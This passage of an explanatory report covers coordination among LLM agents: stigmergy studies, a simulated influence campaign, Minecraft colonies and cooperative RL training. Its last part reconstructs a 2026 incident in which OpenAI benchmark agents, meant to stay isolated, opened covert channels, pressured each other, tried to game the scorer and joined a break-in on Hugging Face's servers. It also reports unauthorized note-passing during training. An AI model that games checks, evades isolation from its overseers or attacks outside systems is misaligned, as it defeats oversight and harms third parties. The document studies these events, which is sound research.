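These results are from 2025 models. ALEM tested newer models, but its agents see a larger area and always know where their teammates are, so it can't show whether newer models cope better with a narrow view.

### Coordinating through traces

Ants can find food together without sending messages. An ant leaves a scent on its way home, and others follow the trail and add to it, so the scent on good routes grows stronger. Biologists call this *stigmergy*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, task queues and code repositories as equivalents for language models. PyBot's agents coordinated partly this way whenever they copied the current main version.

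*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) tested three agents that kept no memory between turns. They could send messages and use a shared store of text that gradually decayed, so they had to rewrite anything they wanted to keep. Without being told to, they cooperated, found ways to manage the store and developed long, changing narratives. A group can therefore maintain a common project even if no member remembers it. But the agents had no set task, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept to a particular goal.

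Other researchers have extended the idea to whole societies. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites *SwarmWorld*, a study of technological evolution among agents that coordinate through traces. It is important to compare any such society with the same number of agents searching alone, because a thousand agents may invent a lot simply by making many attempts.

*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) made this comparison for agents that improve their written procedures over time. Each agent had a fixed budget of tokens to spend on studying another agent's procedure or on working. The agents built on each other's procedures, but as a population they did no better than independent agents that spent the same number of tokens. Studying another agent's procedure uses tokens that could have gone into finding something new, and if every agent prefers to copy, there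 are fewer new procedures to copy.

The teams that Park and colleagues studied did benefit from sharing, but their harness made each agent claim a different approach. The agents in *From Solo to Social Learning* chose whom to learn from and pursued their own interests rather than a shared goal. Leaving useful traces is therefore probably not enough, but limiting who sees them could keep agents from all following the same trace. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated society whose agents leave lasting artifacts, cites research in which groups of language models innovated most when each member was connected to only some of the others.

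### A simulated influence campaign

In ALEM, agents have to combine different actions. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studies a goal that agents can also serve by all doing much the same thing. The researchers simulated a social network with 50 agents. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag, while the other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds, in which agents could post, comment, re-share and follow, and the researchers ran each version three times.

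The campaign agents worked under one of three conditions:

- With a **common goal**, they knew what to promote but not who else was promoting it.
- With **teammate awareness**, they also knew which accounts belonged to the campaign.
- With **collective decision-making**, they also met privately every five rounds and looked at how their posts had done. Each proposed three recommendations, and a separate agent merged these into a ranked list of five.

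Orlando and colleagues measured coordination partly by the density of the network, which is the share of possible links between campaign agents that exist. Ten agents have 90 possible links, since each can follow the nine others, so 45 links would give a density of 0.5. The researchers also measured how often links went both ways, how similar the agents' posts were in meaning and how much the agents re-shared the same posts. To judge the campaign's influence, they measured how many ordinary agents adopted the hashtag and how soon.

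The agents coordinated more with each step from sharing a goal to making decisions collectively. Their network grew denser, their posts became more similar, and they re-shared the same material closer together in time. Most of the increase came from telling them who their teammates were, and the meetings to make collective decisions added little.

Copies of one model with the same instructions will write similar posts even if they ignore each other, but this can't explain the increase because the agents had the same basic instructions in all three conditions. Some of the increase follows almost directly from telling agents who their teammates were, since an agent can't deliberately support teammates it can't identify. The measures also treat similarity as coordination, which suits a campaign but not most work. If three agents in the invoice job all made the same repair, they would look highly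 coordinated even though two of the repairs were redundant. The ordinary users were language models too, so the spread of the hashtag is weak evidence of how people would react.

For an operator, the result still suggests trying a list of members before adding meetings. But a list can have effects that nobody intended.

### Fifty agents and one piece of bone meal

*Project Sid* (2024) reported that many agents living together in the game Minecraft developed specialized roles, changed their collective rules and spread a religion. In 2026, Y Combinator Labs and the start-up Olam Labs put 50 agents into Minecraft and told them only to build a thriving civilization. All ran on OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.1 Sol. They could message each other, run programs, write shared documents and use a directory of all 50 names, according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*.

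Nobody appointed a leader, but 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to Ada, the first name in the directory. She received 616 direct messages in three hours and became the agent others asked for permission. In effect, she became the colony's leader because she was listed first. A harness could avoid this by shuffling the directory for each agent.

Monsters killed 22 agents before the twentieth minute. An agent that died lost its equipment but came back immediately, so death was a minor setback. Even so, Ada later told the agents to wait in lit, closed shelters until they had a short task to do. This reduced the danger, but the colony gathered less and food ran short.

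The agents then spent more and more time on procedure. Four of them took eleven minutes to appoint one agent to apply one piece of bone meal, the game's fertilizer, to one wheat plant. Another time, an agent threw a roast chicken to a hungry colleague, but a third picked it up and ate it. The agents investigated and banned throwing food. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that the word "throw" appeared in 7 messages before this and 125 afterwards, 85 of them warnings. The agents sent about 5,900 messages in all but did not build a thriving civilization.

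This was a single run with one model, so it can't show how often such a colony fails. But it shows that a stronger model than any in ALEM can still lose hours to coordination. ALEM's agents usually cooperated too little, whereas these agents consulted each other about tasks that one of them could have done alone.

A smaller Minecraft team did much better that October. Google told four agents running on its closed model Gemini 4 Argon to kill the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, and assigned no roles. They succeeded after 27 hours, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. PlayGround.ru's *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла Minecraft* adds that they divided the work within ten minutes and recorded their mistakes in a shared memory. When one agent drowned with all twelve items needed to find the dragon, it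 sent a teammate the location, and the teammate recovered them in time.

| | Civilization | Ender Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 | 4 |
| Duration | 3 hours | 27 hours |
| Messages per agent per hour | 39 | 2 |
| Deaths per agent per hour | 0.2 | 5.6 |

The Gemini agents died about 25 times as often and kept going. They could tell that they had not yet reached their goal, while the agents in the other game had no way to tell whether their civilization was thriving. Team size and model also differed, so the goal may not fully explain the difference. But agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol were not always so timid. In team battles against Claude Opus 5.5, they used more aggressive strategies, and when a software bug stopped them from breaking blocks, they diagnosed it and shared workarounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*.

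### From games to files and tests

ALEM probably makes coordination look harder than it is in software development. Language models are poor at spatial reasoning, and an agent has to walk to the right side of a tree before it can help cut it down. Programmers almost never have to act at the same time. One agent can save a function in a repository and another can use it a minute or a day later. Agents can also undo a bad edit, so they have less reason to be as cautious as Ada's colony.

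The game is easier in one respect, because it tells agents which targets need help and how many agents must help. When Tessera and colleagues left out these hints and the rules for cooperating, Gemma-4-31B's coordination score fell from 8.8% to 0.7%, although the agents could still send messages. In the invoice job, nothing shows that the rounding worker relies on the date function. A harness could supply such a hint by listing everything that uses a function before an agent edits it.

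The researchers who ran the civilization test say its agents' behaviour "felt similar to patterns seen while working with coding agents", which also fixate on one step or role and become too careful when something looks risky. This is only an impression, but it is plausible for projects with a broad goal. Coding agents with a test suite could see that they had made no progress for an hour. The colony had no such measure. Even a crude count of food stored and houses built, posted every ten minutes, might have shown that hiding was doing more harm than the monsters had.

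## Teaching small open-weight models to cooperate

The language models in ALEM had never practised the game, and most of them cooperated poorly. An operator who has a model's weights can train it to cooperate. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator of Kimi's swarm. OpenAI trains some of its closed models alongside other agents. Noam Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train", according to Understanding AI. On 26 November 2026, Hugging Face published a small experiment in training a whole team. Anyone can repeat it in about five hours on two rented H200 GPUs for roughly $50.

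### Four agents and four numbers

Each of four agents receives a whole number from 1 to 99 and the names of its teammates. The team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. The agents run on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model whose weights take about 1.2 GB at 16 bits. They share one *policy*, the learned rule a model uses to choose what to write next, so each training update changes all four.

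The task comes from *Simple Scaling of Swarms via Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (*s³*; Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026). Agents have one tool for sending a message to a single teammate or to everyone, and another for opening messages they have received. When a message arrives, the recipient sees who sent it, but not the contents until it opens the message. The agents work at the same time and can't see each other's reasoning. Their instructions explain the task and include a sample message, but don't assign roles.

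Suppose agents A, B, C and D hold 42, 7, 73 and 7. When a trained team succeeds, each agent typically starts by sending its number to all the others. A opens its three messages and notes who sent which number, so it knows that the two sevens are separate entries. It submits 7, 7, 42, 73, and the team succeeds even if the other three agents make mistakes.

In a typical early failure, D reasons at length before sending anything. A notice about a new message interrupts it, and D turns to its inbox and never sends its own number. Meanwhile, B has sent its 7 only to A. A therefore lacks D's number, D lacks B's, and C lacks both. When the harness requests final answers, the agents guess the missing numbers. In the fifth training update, around 40% of agents interrupted this way never sent a message, compared with about 12% of the others.

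Every agent then receives the same reward:

reward = success × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

Success counts as 1 or 0, and a successful team's score falls as it uses more of its writing allowance. A team that succeeds with a quarter of its allowance gets about 0.94, and one that uses all of it gets 0.75. A failed team gets 0 however little it wrote, because rewarding failed teams for writing less would teach them to give up early.

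### From 6.6% to 82.3%

In oaoage's *TRL* (2026), the team's success rate rose from an average of 6.6% over the first five of 75 training updates to 82.3% over the last five. The number of tokens generated per attempt fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. The trained team also solved 26 of 32 problems not seen in training. With so few problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 91%.

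Running the untrained team eight times on each problem and picking the best attempt solved only 37.5% of the problems and used about 103,000 tokens per problem. On this task, an operator with limited hardware would gain far more from training than from repeated attempts.

Most of a team's tokens go into reasoning, so the team can write less overall while sharing more. During training in the original study, an agent's initial reasoning shrank from at least 700 words to about 65, while the share of teams in which at least one agent never sent a message fell from about half to under a tenth.

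The 82.3% comes from a single training run, so another random seed might give a noticeably different result. A second run, using Hugging Face's own training library, had reached 60.9% on unseen problems after 50 updates. The task is also tiny, and the agents needed to communicate only because the experiment split up information that one agent could have held. Hugging Face didn't test a single agent with all four numbers and the same budget. It plans to compare teams with single agents on other tasks in later posts, according to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026).

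### The original study and a second task

Jha and colleagues trained for longer, with 200 updates of 256 team attempts each. They also trained a slightly larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, to find the exit of a maze. The maze branches three ways at each of three levels, giving 27 dead ends, one of which hides the exit. Each agent explores its own copy, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent gets out. An agent could find the exit alone, but a full search can take 780 moves, usually more than its 8,192 tokens allow.

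The table gives success rates for four agents on unseen problems.

| Training | Sorting numbers | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.6% | 84.9% |
| Team reward, with messages | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitating successful teams | 34.9% | not tested |
| Team reward, no messages | not tested | 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone, best of four | not tested | 80.2% |

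In the maze, most of the cooperation came from a strategy that people had scripted. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the model imitate scripted explorers that announced which branch they would search and reported the ones they had finished. This imitation alone enabled the team to solve 84.9% of mazes, and reinforcement learning added less than five percentage points. Without the script, the trained team solved only 13.5%, about the same as agents trained alone.

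The sorting team had no such demonstrations, so its improvement is better evidence that cooperation can be learned from a reward. But training mainly taught a weak model to follow its instructions reliably. The agents didn't have to invent a way to communicate, because the instructions included a sample message announcing the number forty-two. Late in training, 23% of messages still contained a phrase from that sample, and when agents misstated their own number, "forty-two" was by far the most common error.

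### Larger teams and new tasks

The researchers trained only teams of four agents but tested teams of up to 16. With eight agents, the sorting team succeeded about 55% of the time, while the other methods almost completely failed. Its lead shrank to 18 points with 12 agents, and every method did badly with 16.

The task is harder for larger teams because one agent has to collect everyone's number. If each number independently reaches that agent with probability q, the agent gets all of them with probability q^(N − 1) in a team of N. At q = 0.95, that is 86% for four agents and 46% for sixteen. Long chains of steps fail for the same reason. In this task, a shared file listing the numbers would avoid most of the problem.

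With four agents on each side, the trained team beat separate agents by 9 points, but that lead was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. With six, it won by about 7 points. With eight, the difference was negligible, because extra agents make the maze easier even if they never communicate.

Some agents in the maze reported a branch as empty without searching it properly. When the reporting agent had seen at most half the branch, the exit was there 13% of the time. Teams in which an agent read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded in 61% of attempts, compared with 89% for other teams.

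Jha and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and did not report testing either model on a new task. Their results show that a skill can carry over to somewhat larger teams doing the same task, but not whether training an agent to share numbers would make it better at sharing the work of repairing a program.

### Which agent helped?

During training, eight separate teams attempt the same problem. Each team's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of the eight teams, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training applies the same advantage to everything the team's agents wrote.

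Suppose two of the eight teams succeed and earn a reward of 0.9 each, while the other six get 0. The average is 0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.39, so the advantage is +1.73 for each successful team and −0.58 for each failed one. The table shows what the agents in one successful team and one failed team might have done.

| Agent | Successful team | Advantage | Failed team | Advantage |
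|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sends its number, submits the correct list | +1.73 | sends its number | −0.58 |
| B | sends its number | +1.73 | sends its number | −0.58 |
| C | sends its number | +1.73 | never sends it | −0.58 |
| D | sends its number three times, submits a wrong list | +1.73 | never sends it | −0.58 |

D's repeated messages in the successful team get as much credit as A's correct list. In the failed team, A and B did what they should, but training still makes their messages less likely. This is the *credit assignment problem*. These errors can average out over thousands of attempts, because useful behaviour turns up more often in successful teams. Early in the sorting runs, teams in which each agent announced its number once succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams whose agents exchanged private messages.

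The averaging takes longer in a larger team, where each agent has less influence on the result. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case, learning from a group reward alone takes a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. At that rate, a thousand agents could need 250 times as many examples as four. Training a small team and running a larger one avoids the need for these extra examples, but only to the extent that the skill carries over to the larger team.

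Rewarding each agent for its own answer made the sorting team perform badly. An agent's number helps only its teammates, so the agent earned nothing by sending it. By the end of training, agents that stayed silent were correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages, but teams with a silent agent did worse. In the maze, individual rewards did no harm, because an agent could use its teammates' reports to reach the exit itself.

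A more precise method estimates how the result would have changed if one agent had acted differently. In the failed team above, a message from C to everyone would have given D all four numbers, so C deserves more blame than A. In a real project, these estimates require extra runs or a second model that predicts the outcome. The Decoder's *Multi-agent training aims to improve coordination on complex tasks* describes a compromise from Imperial College London and Ant Group that judges an orchestrator by the final answer and each worker by both its own task and its contribution to the whole. This works when the agents have separate roles, which they don't have in a leaderless team.

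### Changing partners and rare rewards

The value of an action also changes as the other agents learn. In the sorting task, a silent agent can still collect the other three numbers, so the team can succeed if at least three agents send theirs to everyone. Assume that any agent with all four numbers answers correctly. If each of agent A's partners sends its number 10% of the time, A raises the team's chance of success from 0.1% to 2.8% by sending its own. If they send theirs half the time, A raises it from 12.5% to 50%. If they always do, A adds nothing. Sending a number therefore earns almost no reward early in training, even though the team needs to learn to do it. Moonshot avoided the problem of changing partners by freezing Kimi's workers.

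Long tasks slow learning further. If all eight teams fail, they receive the same reward and provide no training signal. Early in the sorting runs, about 3% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and all problems equally hard, all eight would have failed on 78% of problems. On a project that a team completes once in a thousand attempts, all eight would fail more than 99% of the time.

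Each attempt also takes longer. If every attempt took nine days, as PyBot did, 75 sequential updates would take 675 days, even if all the attempts for each update ran in parallel. Rewarding intermediate results would help. In the invoice job, for example, a team could earn a small reward for each additional test that passes. But agents can learn to collect such rewards without achieving the goal, much as some agents in the Gemma challenge passed the quality check while damaging the model.

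### SearchSwarm and longer research tasks

*SearchSwarm* (June 2026) trained a model to delegate work on research questions that need many searches. Its developers first wrote a harness that guides an orchestrator in splitting up a question, briefing workers and combining their findings with citations. They then used the harness to produce examples of good delegation and trained the model to imitate them. The model and a training set of about 6,700 examples are available to download from Hugging Face.

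The model has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so at 4 bits it needs about 15 GB and fits on a consumer graphics card. Its developers report that it gets the best results among models of similar size on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, GAIA and another search benchmark, and that it competes with models more than ten times larger. SearchSwarm's tasks are much closer to useful work than the sorting task. Its results also suggest that imitation can teach delegation when the examples are good, even though imitating successful teams worked poorly for sorting.

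However, the developers found that the training also helped the model when it worked alone. This is useful to an operator, but it means some of the gain probably comes from better general research habits. In Jha and colleagues' maze, by contrast, an agent trained in a team did 8 points worse by itself than one trained alone.

*SearchSwarm* also keeps the orchestrator in charge, and work on each question ends with an answer. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains one policy for both the orchestrator and its workers, and its harness checks every worker's report before the orchestrator sees it. If a report fails, the worker has to revise it or do more research. Such a check might have caught some of the false reports in the maze, though a long project would also need a way to correct reports that turn out to be wrong days later.

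### Evidence for long-term shared goals

None of these experiments required agents to retain a goal after their context windows had filled up. A stronger test would be to train a team on many software projects and then give it new ones that take several days. The harness could replace half the agents midway to test whether the newcomers continue with the same goal.

The trained team would also have to beat one agent with the same information, training and total number of tokens. This comparison matters because a single agent can achieve much of a team's gain. Jha and colleagues cite Avalon-M1, a 120-billion-parameter model that learned from a collective reward to run an organization of up to eight specialists. A single agent with the same number of tokens and longer reasoning achieved about three fifths of its gain. Repeating the training several times would show how much the result depends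 on luck.

Broad goals would need a different reward as well. The sorting task has one correct list and the maze has one exit, so a program can score every attempt. If another model had to judge whether a team had made the invoice program more attractive to small firms, the team might learn to get high scores from that judge instead of improving the program.

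## OpenAI's agents in July 2026: coordination nobody asked for

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI formed a swarm that lasted just over three days. They were working on separate tasks, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. Unlike Hugging Face's number-sorting agents, they had no list of teammates and no common reward.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the swarm's messages and about 1,300 agent transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

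### Separate tasks and a common problem

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by submitting a piece of data called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents were taking the test, but some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

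Late on 8 July, one agent decided that its task was impossible. It had discovered that it could leave short texts on an internal service that all the agents used, and it posted a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so each came up about 47 times as often as an ordinary task. Agents with impossible tasks couldn't get any further alone, and they all wanted a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them. This was a shared goal in the full sense, although nobody had assigned it. On 11 July, about 700 agents joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

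### Teams, assignments and a successor

Some agents looked for others with exactly the same task and teamed up with them. Larger projects brought together dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks. More than a quarter of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify were questions or requests, whereas agents in the survival game ALEM almost never asked anything.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself to the founder. It had the same task and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder's own budget was running low, so it sent the new agent a file with its findings and the state of its projects. The new agent learned from the file, for example, that it didn't need to inspect one piece of software again.

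The successor then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received an assignment that originated with the successor. With a sample this small, the true share could be between about 17% and 48%. The successor probably became a leader because it had the founder's notes and the budget to act on them, which is a better reason than being listed first in a directory, as Ada was in the Minecraft colony.

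Its role soon shrank. It sent close to 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other agents had begun to coordinate the attack. Many agents didn't wait for orders at all. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an assignment or division of labour in 25. (An agent could have several reasons.)

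The agents also developed signals for managing shared work. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait, "STOP" to tell them to stop and "VETO" to block a proposal. An important file could have an *owner*, the only agent allowed to change it. In one team, such a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and left the file as it was.

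Other conventions arose because the board was crowded. Its full listing reached 14 megabytes, or about 3.5 million tokens at four characters per token, which is more than even Kimi K3's context window can hold. One agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea. This time a partner adopted it, then other agents copied it, and one mailbox eventually received 124 entries. The agents had no instructions from a harness or a leader to create mailboxes.

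### Agents that gave up their own result

An agent could not watch the scorer, because the scorer started only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program before submitting, which would report to the board when the scorer ran. An agent that did this would gain nothing from the report, and a faulty program could make it fail its task.

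Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on 9 July and showed that it could work. Interest then faded until the successor appointed agents to continue the project and recruit volunteers. On 11 July, after a dozen or more agents had offered help, one volunteer's program returned the beginning of the command that started the scorer. This is one of the clearest cases of the swarm doing something that a single agent could not, however long it ran. Agents also resumed the project after most of its first participants had gone.

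Recruiters sometimes applied pressure. One agent promised to join a risky experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. A recruiter told it that its own result was already worthless and that the experiment could save hundreds of others. The agent's reasoning suggests it gave in. However, the agent that invented the reporting program removed its own copy minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others.

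Some of the agents called this altruism, but many volunteers had concluded that they would fail anyway, so by their own reckoning they had little to lose. They may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One reasoned, "We should obey collective." Still, Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, and they noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing.

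### Days spent on a check that did not exist

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting these flags. But they concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, a feature OpenAI had never switched on.

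Because of the mistake, most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack went into making improper results look legitimate. Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" and warned newcomers not to look at their own. The volunteers who thought they had nothing to lose could still have passed.

The mistake persisted partly because of the board. When the founder handed over its work, it described the strict scorer to its successor as an established fact. The notes saved the successor from repeating an inspection, but they also discouraged it from questioning the assumption. Most of the agents ran on the same model, so they were likely to share the misreading. The agents also never saw a score. They hoped a reporting program would reveal whether a volunteer had passed, which might have corrected their mistake, but they had not managed this by 13 July.

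They made smaller mistakes in coordination too:

- One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied in time, so it went ahead.
- Another found that someone had overwritten its work although it had posted a "HOLD".
- Agents tried to predict when their environments would restart. They saw patterns in very little data, and at least one wrong forecast caused others to rush their plans.
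- An agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The swarm built tools and gathered information, but by 13 July it had not found the general method it was looking for.

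### What made the swarm possible

The agents were very similar. About 95% of the participants ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood messages that contained too little context for an outsider, probably because their habits and tasks were similar. Uniform teams also coordinated better than mixed ones in ALEM. But similarity would have helped less if the agents' interests had conflicted. A method of fooling the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and one agent's success took nothing from the others.

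When an agent's environment restarted, the agent lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board, so some agents saved their notes there. After the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated, another group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages.

Some agents had budgets large enough to run for several days. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task has more time to explore its surroundings and find other agents' messages, so this doesn't necessarily mean that longer reasoning makes a model more cooperative.

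The remaining condition was training. OpenAI trains its models to launch a small number of helpers and exchange messages with them through an official tool. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown has explained that this was hard to teach because earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents had also communicated without the official tool. One agent would leave a note in a shared place, often only as a reminder to itself. Another would find it, infer that other agents were present, and reply. Training then reinforced this behavior. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as passing on data, rose sharply. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates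 one such episode to May, when researchers gave agents tasks that should have been impossible under the test's restrictions.

Nobody asked the agents to cooperate in July, but their training had taught them that cooperation helps. OpenAI believes the agents improvised channels because they had practiced with the official tool. This explanation is plausible but untested. A proper test would be to train the same model without the tool, give it the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment, and see whether the agents still sought each other out.

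### What the agents' own words can show

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of messages to their source and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The accounts of how the agents organized themselves are less certain. Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They warn that its analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

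The agents' vocabulary creates a similar problem, because they wrote of a "collective", "peers" and "sacrifice", which bring to mind loyalty and a common will. The writer Venkatesh Rao, in an essay he labels as AI-assisted, argues that a real resemblance can lead readers to assume much more than the evidence supports. He cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objects to describing the agents as excited or frustrated, and the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that words such as "rogue" draw attention away from badly specified objectives and a badly secured test.

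Rao's position lies between the critics and those who see a new civilization. He thinks the agents clearly made their own plans and, to some extent, organized themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an ultimate goal of their own. This fits the evidence well, because OpenAI had told the agents to pursue a score and the attack was a means to it.

The successor used the founder's notes, and the agent with the spare file waited for objections before restoring it. These actions would count as coordination whatever the agents called themselves, even if their messages had contained only numbers. The wording may still have affected behavior, since an agent might follow a request from "the collective" more readily than one from a stranger. Researchers could test this by rewording the messages and leaving everything else the same.

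As with PyBot, a run without the message board would show how much the board contributed. Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability, working alone, probably could not have reached some of the swarm's milestones. Their judgment is convincing for the reports that arrived after an agent had stopped, but remains an estimate for most of the other work.

### Would open-weight models do the same?

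*The agents, they just want to talk* (September 2026), by the programmer snats, describes a small public experiment with the closed model GPT-5.6. Snats gave five agents a shared folder and told them to live as long as possible. Each agent could write only a limited number of tokens, but could take more from a common pool. The agents raced for the pool at first, then left each other notes and began to cooperate. Their instructions had told them to leave observations and questions in the folder, so the communication was partly prompted.

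In another run, the agents had to sign their messages in a single file. They publicly promised to cooperate while taking tokens from each other, which a bug in the software let them do. One agent took 1,750 tokens from another that had started with 2,000. These are only two informal runs, but in contrast to OpenAI's swarm, they suggest that copies of a model can recognize each other and still compete when one agent's gain is another's loss. An operator who wants a cooperative swarm should avoid making agents compete for a fixed budget.

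The open-weight agents that built PyBot had a message board and information about its purpose from the start. Their work shows that DeepSeek models can use a board for nine days, but it doesn't show that they would look for one if they had none. The agents in the Gemma challenge formed groups unprompted, but some of those agents ran on closed models.

An operator could easily reproduce most of the conditions behind OpenAI's swarm on his own server. He can run many copies of one model, give them a permanent shared record and let them work for as long as the hardware allows. Size may not be a great obstacle either, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and open-weight models trail closed ones by only months. Training is the least certain condition, because neither Kimi's training nor Hugging Face's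 small experiment shows that a large open-weight model would start cooperating with unfamiliar agents on unrelated tasks.

The software and instructions around a model may matter as much as its weights. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with those it uses in its products and found that they could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A self-hosted model has only the instructions and checks that its operator provides. An operator could also give agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI's agents had strong reasons to keep trying, and those with hopeless tasks caused most of the trouble.

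A swarm with no operator would also need computing power and a steady supply of money to pay for it. OpenAI's agents gained the use of some outside computers, but the models themselves kept running at OpenAI's expense. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the swarm ended their runs. Activity on the board then fell steeply. Replacing OpenAI's support could be expensive, since Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing just to analyse the records. An open-weight swarm would have the advantage of public weights, but it would still need somewhere to run them. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' success on component tasks of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But it doubted that they could replicate themselves under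 real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the components in sequence and keep the copies running.
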